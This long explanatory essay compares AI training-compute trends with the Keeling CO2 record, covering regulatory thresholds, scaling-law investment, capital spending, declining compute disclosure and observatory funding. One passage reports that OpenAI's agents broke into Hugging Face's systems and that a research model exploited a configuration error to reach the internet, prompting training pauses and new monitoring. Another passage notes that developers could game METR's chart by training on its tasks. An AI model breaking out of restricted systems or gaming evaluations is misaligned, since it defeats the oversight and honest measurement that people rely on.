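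The harder problem is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in 17 months, so a rule meant for a few exceptional models soon covers many. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model three years later with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table. Lawmakers could raise the threshold to address the first problem, but that would worsen the second.

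### Comparison with a carbon dioxide target

Carbon dioxide targets are based on the harm they are meant to limit. The Paris Agreement commits governments to keep warming well below 2 °C. That limit was a political choice, but it can be converted into a carbon dioxide concentration using climate sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 3 °C, carbon dioxide alone would eventually bring 2 °C of warming at about 440 ppm, and the IPCC's likely range for sensitivity gives roughly 390 to 480 ppm. Other gases and the slow response of the oceans complicate the calculation, but it is clear how the number was derived and which evidence would change it. When the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues proposed a target of 350 ppm in 2008, they argued for it using records of ancient climates, and other scientists could dispute their interpretation.

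White House officials chose 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold in the executive order, and European negotiators chose 10²⁵ for the EU Act. Both figures seem to follow the largest models of the day, and neither was derived from a level of harm. GPT-4's training compute, estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. There was no formula in 2023 for converting FLOP into danger, so no one could have done much better, and a stricter or looser number would have been about as easy to defend.

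A concentration target is also a ceiling for the whole world, and 440 ppm will trap the same amount of heat in 2050 as it does now. A compute threshold applies to one model at a time and imposes duties rather than a ban, and developers can avoid those duties by stopping just short of it. In climate policy, it most resembles the US Environmental Protection Agency's reporting rule, which from 2010 required most industrial sites emitting at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions. The agency chose that figure to capture most industrial emissions without burdening small firms, not to mark the point at which emissions become dangerous.

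## Scaling laws as a guide to investment, 2020 to 2026

A developer has to pay for a large training run before anyone knows how good the model will be. Scaling laws reduce that risk, because the developer can first estimate the model's loss from much cheaper runs:

1. Train a series of small models of increasing size, using the data and methods planned for the large one.
2. Record each model's training compute and its loss on text held back from training.
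3. Fit a scaling law with a floor to those points.
4. Put the large run's planned compute into the formula and calculate the loss.

Suppose the largest of the small runs uses a ten-thousandth of the compute planned for the large run and ends with a reducible loss (the part above the floor) of 0.80. With Hoffmann's published constants, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%. Four tenfold increases would bring it to 0.80 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.19. If the large run would cost $100 million, the small one costs about $10,000 at the same price per FLOP.

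### Predicting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), tuning a run of that size by trial and error is impractical, so engineers built training methods that behave predictably at every scale. They trained smaller models with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a scaling law that included a minimum achievable loss. Shortly after the large run began, and without using its partial results, they predicted its final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that wasn't in the training data. The actual loss fell almost exactly on the fitted line.

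*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses data points read off OpenAI's chart. The smallest models had used about a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute, so OpenAI fitted its law over roughly six orders of magnitude and extrapolated across four more. The result is impressive, but it is a single forecast that OpenAI made and checked itself, and a company might not publish a forecast that failed.

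OpenAI also tried to forecast a measure closer to usefulness, the share of problems GPT-4 would solve on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Most of the forecasts were close, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Other abilities were harder to forecast. One test checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

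Investors need a link between a model's loss and its abilities, since nobody pays for a lower loss in itself. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), researchers trained models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that training loss predicted scores on later tasks. On some tasks, scores began to rise only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. A company could therefore work backwards from a target score to the loss, compute and budget required. The researchers worried that their result might encourage companies to waste compute on ever larger models in pursuit of new abilities, and they warned that past trends might not hold for larger models.

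### Altman's case for spending

In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the argument for investment in a short essay, *Three Observations*. He made these claims:

- A model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", which are mainly training compute, data and inference compute. A developer can apparently "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains".
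- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and people use much more of it as a result.
- The social and economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises in equal steps.

He concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

Taken alone, the claim about logarithms is an argument against spending, close to Ord's complaint about scaling. If intelligence rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in resources, each unit costs ten times as much as the one before. Altman's conclusion therefore depends on his claim about value. Larger investments pay better than smaller ones if each extra unit multiplies the model's value by more than ten, and worse if it multiplies it by less. Value that grows faster than exponentially would eventually exceed that threshold. But Altman, whose company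 depended on investors believing him, offered no data for this claim and no unit for intelligence, and the scaling laws he cited predict loss, not economic value.

### The money and the chips

The largest technology companies were already spending heavily by then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that their capital spending on data centres, chips and other lasting equipment quadrupled after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $257.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $496.7 billion in the same months of 2026, a rise of 93%, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on a Turkish investment site. The table shows that spending beside the companies' plans for the full year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks those plans each quarter.

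| Company | Spent, January to September 2026 | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $132 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $106 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $83.1 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $496.7 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

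Fitzgerald's own total for the nine months is higher, over $515 billion, presumably because he counts some leased equipment. Some of the money goes to things other than AI, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

The companies can no longer cover this spending with cash from their operations. Five companies, including Oracle, spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion from operations, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had projected that spending would overtake operating cash in the third quarter, and it did. In their most recent quarter, the five spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

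The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 the rate was about sixfold a year. Epoch AI also found hints of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Part of that growth comes from better chips and part from more money. Since 2023 the computing power a dollar buys has risen 49% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives about 1.7, so spending on chips must have grown by roughly 70% a year. If spending stayed flat, the computing power sold each quarter would double about every 21 months instead of every nine.

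Training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and chip sales 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's new computing power doubles every year. Developers can keep this up for a while by moving chips from other work or training for longer, but the share can't exceed 100%. Eventually the growth of training compute has to slow towards that of the chip supply.

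### Moore's law as a target

The chip industry had been through something similar. Carver Mead, the engineer who coined the name "Moore's law", said in a 1992 talk that the curve looks like a physical law in retrospect but is "really a thing about human activity" to the people living through it. In 2000 Moore called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy: "Companies recognize if they don't move that fast, they fall behind." From the 1990s the industry also published joint roadmaps, so makers of equipment and materials knew what the next generation of chips would need and when. Suppliers that trusted the roadmaps had their machines ready on time, and this made the roadmaps come true.

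Both quotations appear in *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), a LessWrong essay whose author had once written a task for METR. The essay applies the comparison to METR's chart of time horizons, the lengths of task that AI models can complete half the time. It argues that the chart both predicts and causes the rise in AI's abilities, and that the chart probably increases the risk of catastrophe, though the author is unsure. The argument requires only that people invest because they expect the line to continue, not that companies train their models on METR's tasks.

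There is some evidence that capability trends guide investment. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of AI systems on long tasks, and cited METR's measurements. Sequoia Capital's *2026* (2026) extends the trend to tasks that take a human expert a full day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to outdo each other's scores on METR's chart, and that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of continuing its rise (republished in Malaysia's *The Star* as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026)). An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called the chart a "load bearing institution" for the world's stock markets, perhaps half in jest.

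This evidence only weakly supports a causal claim. None of it identifies an investment that someone made because of the chart, and capital spending had been climbing for two years before METR published it. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) also suspected that the chart had influenced significant investment, but mainly from anecdotes. The same post describes how a company could lengthen its models' measured horizons by training them on cybersecurity contests. A rise caused by investment is still accurate because investment makes models more capable, but training aimed at the test can raise the line by more than the models have improved.

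Someone replying to the LessWrong essay pointed out that METR published the chart on 19 March 2025, so it can't have affected models released before then. Those models make up most of the original trend line, which had a doubling time of about seven months. According to Roose, the doubling time had fallen to three to four months by the spring of 2026. The chart may have contributed to the speed-up, but so may the new reasoning models, and nobody has separated the two effects.

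The relationship between compute and loss doesn't depend on anyone's will, and the same reply argued that this makes scaling laws more like laws of physics than like Moore's law. But developers decide how soon to buy ten times the compute, and charts with calendar time on the horizontal axis combine the effects of those decisions with the scaling law. With Hoffmann's constants, fivefold annual growth in compute lowers the reducible loss by about 22% a year. Under the same scaling law, if developers' budgets stopped growing and they relied on cheaper chips alone, compute would grow 1.49-fold a year and the reducible loss would fall by about 6% a year.

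According to the essay, the best counter-argument is that governments also learn from the chart, but investors and AI companies can do more with it than the public can. The essay urges evaluators to choose measurements that imply how AI development should change, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model's behaviour. It may be too hard on METR, which can't control who reads its results, and investors had plenty of other reasons to spend. Still, anyone who cites the chart as a warning should expect others to use it to attract investment.

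### What can stop the trend

A trend that depends on spending still helps forecasters, especially over short periods. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the money companies committed in 2026 is good evidence about the compute available in 2028. Further ahead, a forecaster who extends the trend is mostly guessing whether investors will keep investing.

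In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, cited by PYMNTS, 52% expected at least one of the big data-centre operators to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to raise capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. Customers seemed more committed, since none of the 180 senior technology executives whom PYMNTS surveyed between May and July planned to cut their AI budgets. Those interviews came before the Nasdaq 100 share index fell by more than 5.8% in October, partly over fears about returns on AI.

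Physical supply can also run short. In 2025 the bottlenecks in making AI chips were advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and the high-speed memory itself, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts of electricity, roughly what New York State uses. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut was unrelated to its confidence in AI.

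Developers can also choose to slow down. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its upcoming model Astra seemed likely to reach the most dangerous level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the compute used by the monitored work.

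In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. It used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

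Neither pause would be visible on a chart of training compute. At fivefold growth a year, compute grows about 12% in 25 days, the combined length of the two pauses, and even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates can be off by a factor of three. A reader of the chart could therefore miss a deliberate slowdown unless it lasted many months.

Coal companies' customers wanted electricity, so no coal company raised money by promising to keep the Keeling curve rising. But human choices also affect the slope of the curve. Power companies built plants to meet the demand they expected, and cheap electricity from those plants may have helped create some of that demand. Demand forecasts may therefore have been partly self-fulfilling and affected emissions, though the Mauna Loa record was not such a forecast.

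The carbon dioxide level also responds much more slowly than the size of training runs when people change their minds. Plants and oceans absorb only about half of what people emit, so the level would keep rising even if the world cut its emissions by a quarter. The size of the next training run depends on a few companies, and one of them stopped and restarted its most advanced training within 11 days.

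## The fall in disclosure after 2023

Outsiders can determine how many operations a training run used only if the developer discloses the total or enough information to calculate it. The leading developers usually did so until 2023, but most have since stopped. As a result, the newest points on the compute chart, which matter most to forecasters, are the least certain.

### Before and after GPT-4

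Even when disclosure was common, papers on new models seldom gave total training compute in FLOP, but they usually gave enough detail to estimate it. AlexNet's developers reported which graphics cards they used and how many days training took. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so GPT-3 took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or roughly 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. When a paper left something out, outsiders could often ask the developers, as Amodei and Hernandez did for most of the systems in their 2018 chart.

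In March 2023 the technical report on GPT-4 broke with this habit. It described GPT-4 as a Transformer trained to predict the next token and then tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI did not disclose the model size, hardware, training compute, data set construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to give more detail to outside parties who could advise on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Even the chart of its successful loss forecast gave the smaller models' compute only as fractions of GPT-4's, so readers could see how accurate the forecast was but not how much compute the run had used.

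According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, data set sizes or training time for several of their most compute-intensive models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and four had open-source code.

Missing figures can distort a trend as well as reduce the number of data points. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates the real growth, because the developers of some of the largest models have stopped reporting. A chart of only the published figures would show a plateau that may not exist. The compute chart avoids this problem because Epoch AI estimates many of the missing values.

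### How much developers still publish

*Misinformation by Omission* (2025) comes close to measuring the change year by year. It sorted Epoch AI's notable models by what their developers disclosed about environmental costs. One category covers models whose developers published training compute or released the weights (the trained parameters). Between 2010 and 2018, 17% of models were in this category. Direct disclosure of environmental data peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models again came with neither kind of information. The compute-or-weights category doesn't give the share of models with published compute, since releasing the weights also counts. It also makes the early years look more secretive than they were, because a paper that gave only the number of chips and days of training didn't qualify.

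*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of 62 recent systems, found a training compute estimate for 43 of them. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had one, but 19 of the 27 closed systems did not. METR's time horizons exist for 26 of the systems, all of them closed. Only seven systems have both a compute figure and a time horizon, which leaves seven data points for estimating how much longer a task AI can complete with each extra unit of compute. According to the audit, the missing values should not be treated as random, since they depend on who built the model and when.

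Open weights don't guarantee good records either. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) looked at 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each on the hosting site Hugging Face. Only 3.4% came with the number of hours training took, and 7.9% with the number of chips used. But anyone who downloads a model can find its parameter count, which is half of what the formula needs.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

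Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies' openness in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index* since October 2023. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model, such as whether the developer discloses the hardware used in training, and give a point for each satisfactory answer. For the third edition, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 89% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could contest their scores, and gained nearly ten points on average by doing so.

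| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from all the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, public documents for six | 41 | 95 |

Part of the sharp rise and fall in the average scores comes from the index itself. In 2024 companies could publish new information in the reports they submitted, which produced much of the rise. In 2025 the researchers rewrote all but nine of the 100 questions and made several of them stricter. Four of that year's 13 companies were new to the index, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score at 14.

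Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but in 2025 it gave no figure. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stricter questions can hardly explain all of that, since Amazon lost only two points. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025.

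On compute, companies scored 26% on average across nine questions. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero, though Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, co-wrote the 2018 analysis that made training compute a public measure. Most companies named who supplied their computing power, but few disclosed more. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, gave the compute for the final training run. The index requires only one significant figure for this answer, according to guidance quoted in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of disclosure across successive releases. An answer such as "5 × 10²⁵ FLOP" would earn the point and be far more accurate than most outside estimates.

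Wan and colleagues also noticed that the models that Epoch AI believes used the most compute come from the most secretive developers.

### Estimating compute without the developer's help

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had been trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It took the total directly from the developer's announcement for only one of them, Inflection AI's Inflection-2. For seven others, including Meta's Llama 3.1, it could still estimate the total by multiplying parameters by tokens. Its estimates for the other 25 involved more guesswork.

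One method estimates training compute from *hardware and training time*, as OpenAI did for AlexNet. Epoch AI used it for GPT-4, and for xAI's Grok models it also drew on public statements from the company and Elon Musk. It rates its figure for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as one of its more precise, although xAI came joint last in the transparency index. Outsiders know the size of xAI's runs fairly well because Musk talks about them publicly. If a quieter company had trained a larger model, the chart might not show it.

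*Spending* can replace hardware details. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, Epoch AI had only the company's indication that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". The conversion looks roughly like this, with round numbers for the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip:

1. Renting one H100 costs about $2 an hour, so a dollar buys 1,800 seconds.
2. The chip's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and at 40% of peak it does 4 × 10¹⁴.
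3. A dollar therefore buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
4. A budget of $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and $50 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁵.

Epoch AI's published estimate is 3.4 × 10²⁵, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. The top of the range is nine times the bottom, which is about 16 months of progress at fivefold annual growth. The range also starts just above the European compute threshold and ends at the American ones. Anthropic presumably knew the actual figure, but an outsider could only be fairly sure that the model was over the European threshold and couldn't rule out that it had reached the American ones.

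*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) makes the same calculation in reverse, working out the cost of each training run from its chips, training time and utilisation, which it takes from the developers' own papers where possible. These figures were easier to find for the models it covers, which all came out before 2024.

When even the budget is secret, Epoch AI may estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). The method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's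 Llama 3.1 405B, against a true 3.8 × 10²⁵, and overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6.

That test may overstate the method's accuracy, because the models with known compute are mostly open and the method is meant for closed ones. If a closed developer's training methods are more efficient, its model scores better for the same compute and the estimate comes out too high. Epoch AI tried to allow for this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way, because better algorithms would have inflated the figure.

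These estimates also can't serve as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores, because they are based on those scores. A chart of capability against compute that includes them partly plots benchmark scores against themselves.

Some estimates are also based on other estimates. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude Opus 4 at between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by starting from its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and assuming that Sonnet 4 was somewhat larger and Opus 4 larger still. It labels the result speculative.

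Eight of the 33 models have no training compute figure, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, so their scores no longer indicate how much compute went into training. Epoch AI listed the eight because they performed well and their developers had the hardware. It couldn't determine whether another 22 models were above or below the threshold.

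Compute is even harder to estimate for the newest models. In November 2026 the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, which xAI released in July 2025. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have risen more than eightfold in those 16 months. Either no developer kept up that pace, or one did and outsiders can't estimate how much compute it used. Any 2026 model that used more compute than Grok 4 is missing from the chart.

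*Data centres* are harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes a project that uses satellite images and permits to track the compute, power use and construction of large sites. Epoch AI puts the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site trained one model for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4 used. This is a ceiling, and the real run could be far below it because companies also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. IBM told the index's researchers that one of its small models cost about $10 million to build, including $2 million for the final pre-training run.

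### Chip specifications as a measure

The methods based on hardware, spending and data centres all start from a chip's peak speed. In 2026 some hardware specialists argued that published specifications are becoming a poor guide to how much computing AI developers get from their chips. Well-run training jobs reach 35 to 50% of peak speed and poorly run ones as little as 10 to 20%, and the specifications don't cover the software and networking that cause the difference. Nvidia, for example, has split the work of answering users between two kinds of chip, which gets more out of a data centre without raising its peak speed.

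FLOP are also not all equivalent. A modern chip does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to less precise numbers can double its FLOP without doing twice as much useful work. US export controls adjust for this by multiplying speed by the number of bits. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, scores 16,000 either way. Other differences between chips are harder to convert. FuriosaAI, a chip company, builds its processor around a more complex operation than the matrix multiplication that graphics chips perform. Groq puts the memory on the processor itself, so its chip has zero bandwidth to separate high-speed memory, one of the figures that analysts track, but it moves data about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200.

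If this argument is right, forecasters should model each type of chip separately, with its own bottlenecks, instead of extending a single trend line. A model trained on unusual chips could also be more capable than its FLOP count suggests and stay under a regulatory threshold.

The predicted change seems likely to come, but later than the argument suggests. Its proponents concede that graphics chips will probably dominate until 2028, and many of the new designs are mainly for running models that are already trained. For now, not knowing how many chips a company used, or for how long, adds much more error to estimates of training compute than differences between chips do. Where a developer publishes parameter and token counts, the estimate doesn't depend on the chips.

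### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute, time and energy used in training. So in Europe there should be a written record of the training compute that Epoch AI tries to estimate. Developers must give this documentation to regulators on request, but regulators must protect any trade secrets in it. The public is entitled to a summary of the training data. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the list need not give each model's compute.

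California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report when they release one, covering details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. The report doesn't have to include training compute, although the law uses it to decide who must report. New York's RAISE Act also seems unlikely to make developers disclose training compute.

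Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including the number of data points, which can be given as a broad range. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google posted summaries of varying detail by the deadline, according to AlgeriaTech News' *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. xAI sued, arguing that the law forces it to give up trade secrets and violates its right to free speech.

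The US Clean Air Act prevents companies from claiming their emissions data as a trade secret, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the greenhouse gas figures it collects from each site. No equivalent principle applies to training compute.

### The case for secrecy

Competition is the reason developers give most plainly. A compute figure can be useful to rivals, particularly when it is low. If a company learned that a competitor had matched its best model with a fifth of the compute, it would know that a better method existed and was worth looking for. Wan and colleagues also suggest that companies treat their computing power as a strategic advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data.

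The safety argument is that technical detail helps others build dangerous models. This argument is stronger for training methods than for total training compute, since nobody can build a model from its FLOP count alone. Some companies gave the index's researchers reasons for refusing that had little to do with either argument. One said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

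IBM and Writer answered all nine compute questions and remain in business, but their models are small, so they had less to lose than OpenAI or Google. None of these laws requires companies to publish a rounded compute total six months or a year after release, though doing so would give competitors little and greatly improve the public record.

### Sampling without permission

Scripps, NOAA and anyone else can sample the air without emitters' consent. Because the atmosphere mixes everyone's emissions together, any laboratory with a good analyser and reference gases can check the Scripps and NOAA record from its own site. Secrecy by one emitter or a whole country would not change the total in the air.

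Figures for individual emitters are less independent than the Keeling curve. Governments compile national totals largely from fuel statistics and industry reports, which companies or countries can get wrong or falsify. The AI compute chart is more like these inventories than like the Keeling curve, since each point describes one developer's run. Climate scientists can compare the inventories with the measured rise in atmospheric CO2, but training runs leave nothing comparable to measure.

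AI's closest equivalent to a pooled total is the stock of chips. Chipmakers report their revenue to investors, and Epoch AI uses such evidence to estimate how much computing power each leading developer owns or rents. The total limits what all the developers together could have done, but it doesn't show how much computing went into a particular model, or whether anyone trained one at all.

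## Who keeps the records, and on what terms

A record like the Keeling curve needs people who will sample the air every day for decades to one standard, and someone willing to pay them. Two programmes at Mauna Loa Observatory have done most of this work. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography runs the one that Charles David Keeling started, now under his son Ralph, and NOAA runs the other.

### Two programmes on one mountain

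An infrared analyser compares a sample of air with a tank of gas of known composition, so an error in the tank becomes an error in the record. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009) describes the chain of checks that Charles David Keeling built to prevent this. Staff compared each tank in daily use 20 to 30 times with a longer-lasting tank at the observatory, and 30 times with tanks at Scripps both before and after its use. They compared the longer-lasting tanks at least 50 times with others at Scripps. The chain began with gases whose carbon dioxide the laboratory had measured directly with a manometer, which gauges pressure.

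In the early 1970s, Keeling's group found that its whole carbon dioxide record was too low. Keeling had mixed his reference gases from carbon dioxide and nitrogen, but the analysers respond differently when oxygen is present, as it is in air. The group had to raise every reading by 2.5 to 4 ppm, or three to five years' growth at the 1960s rate. Most earlier findings still held because they relied on differences between readings. The group also kept the old tanks, so it could still link new measurements to old ones.

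According to *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Keeling, 2025), Scripps supplied reference gases to other laboratories until 1995, when NOAA took over. NOAA's laboratory is now the central calibration laboratory for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency. Stations in the WMO's Global Atmosphere Watch network trace their readings to NOAA's gases, so the readings are on the same scale as Hawaii's. NOAA measures at more than 50 stations and Scripps at about a dozen. Other countries mostly measure their own regions, and Morgan and Keeling think fewer than 30 people in the world do this kind of sustained measurement.

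The NOAA and Scripps averages for CO2 at Mauna Loa in May 2026 were 0.3 ppm apart, and both programmes found a rise of 1.8 ppm over the previous May, according to UC San Diego. Each programme can catch the other's technical mistakes, but one budget cut could end both because they share a building, a road and much of their funding. NOAA runs the observatory, gives Scripps an annual grant and has NOAA staff take samples for Scripps.

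### Keeling's funding

Keeling's record nearly stopped within a year of starting. By November 1958 the money from the International Geophysical Year had almost run out, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024). Hans Suess, a chemist at Scripps, asked for about $10,000 of his own research money to go to Keeling.

In 1963 Congress cut the science budget, and the US Weather Bureau stopped paying for research unrelated to forecasting. Keeling gave up his continuous measurements in Antarctica, and managers told the staff at Mauna Loa that the observatory would probably close. The carbon dioxide work needed about $100,000 a year, and Keeling eventually got enough from the National Science Foundation to continue. In the spring of 1964 the analyser broke down, leaving a gap still visible in the curve. The American Institute of Physics blames the gap on poor funding.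 Keeling used the breakdown to argue for a full-time technician.

NSF was an awkward sponsor because its job was to pay for discoveries. Its officials told Keeling that they would not support "routine monitoring" indefinitely, and one programme manager wanted two discoveries a year from the record in return for funding. *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close* (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2025) quotes Keeling's conclusion in his autobiography that "environmental time-series programs have no particular priority in the funding world". NOAA took over the observatory in 1973 and paid for it from a budget for "inadvertent climate modification". The unit in charge grew out of an office that tracked fallout from atomic bomb tests.

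Some of the money for Keeling's measurements came from the industries that produce carbon dioxide. A foundation that car and oil companies had set up to study smog paid for his first survey of the air around California. Later sponsors of the Scripps programme included the oil company BP and the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry supports. This doesn't seem to have hurt the record's credibility, probably because NOAA was measuring the same air and neither sponsor could have changed the result.

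The Keeling curve's fame didn't secure its funding either. When NSF withdrew again, Ralph Keeling's budget fell from about $700,000 a year to $350,000, and he had to cut staff, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. Revkin, in *A Vital Challenge*, quotes the physicist Will Happer, who thinks more carbon dioxide is good for the world but wants the measurements to continue. He says money is short because Congress looks at a long record and asks, "Aren't you finished yet?"

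### From the eruption to the 2027 budget

After lava cut off the observatory in 2022, NOAA staff flew in by helicopter and installed solar panels and batteries to restart the instruments. Road access returned in 2026, though work there is still limited to essential tasks during renovation.

Budget cuts have threatened the record for longer than the lava has. The Trump administration's 2026 budget request would have abolished NOAA's research office and closed Mauna Loa and three other greenhouse gas stations. Ralph Keeling pointed out that NSF, which had rescued his father in 1963, now faced cuts of its own. Congress didn't go along with the request. The bill the House passed in January 2026 gave the research office $634 million, according to *Trump wants to slash funding for federal climate and weather research* (Freedman, 2026).

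The 2027 budget request again proposed cutting funding for Mauna Loa. In May a House committee voted 32–28 for a bill that would cut funding for a group of science agencies, including NOAA, by 31%, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). Gerard's *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (2026) reports that the Senate's draft, released in November, keeps NOAA's research office and roughly maintains funding for its programmes. Neither bill has become law, so at the end of November 2026 NOAA was running on a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December. The White House had reportedly suggested extending it to the end of March. The measurements have continued, but the observatory's budget for next year is not settled.

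### The organisations that track AI

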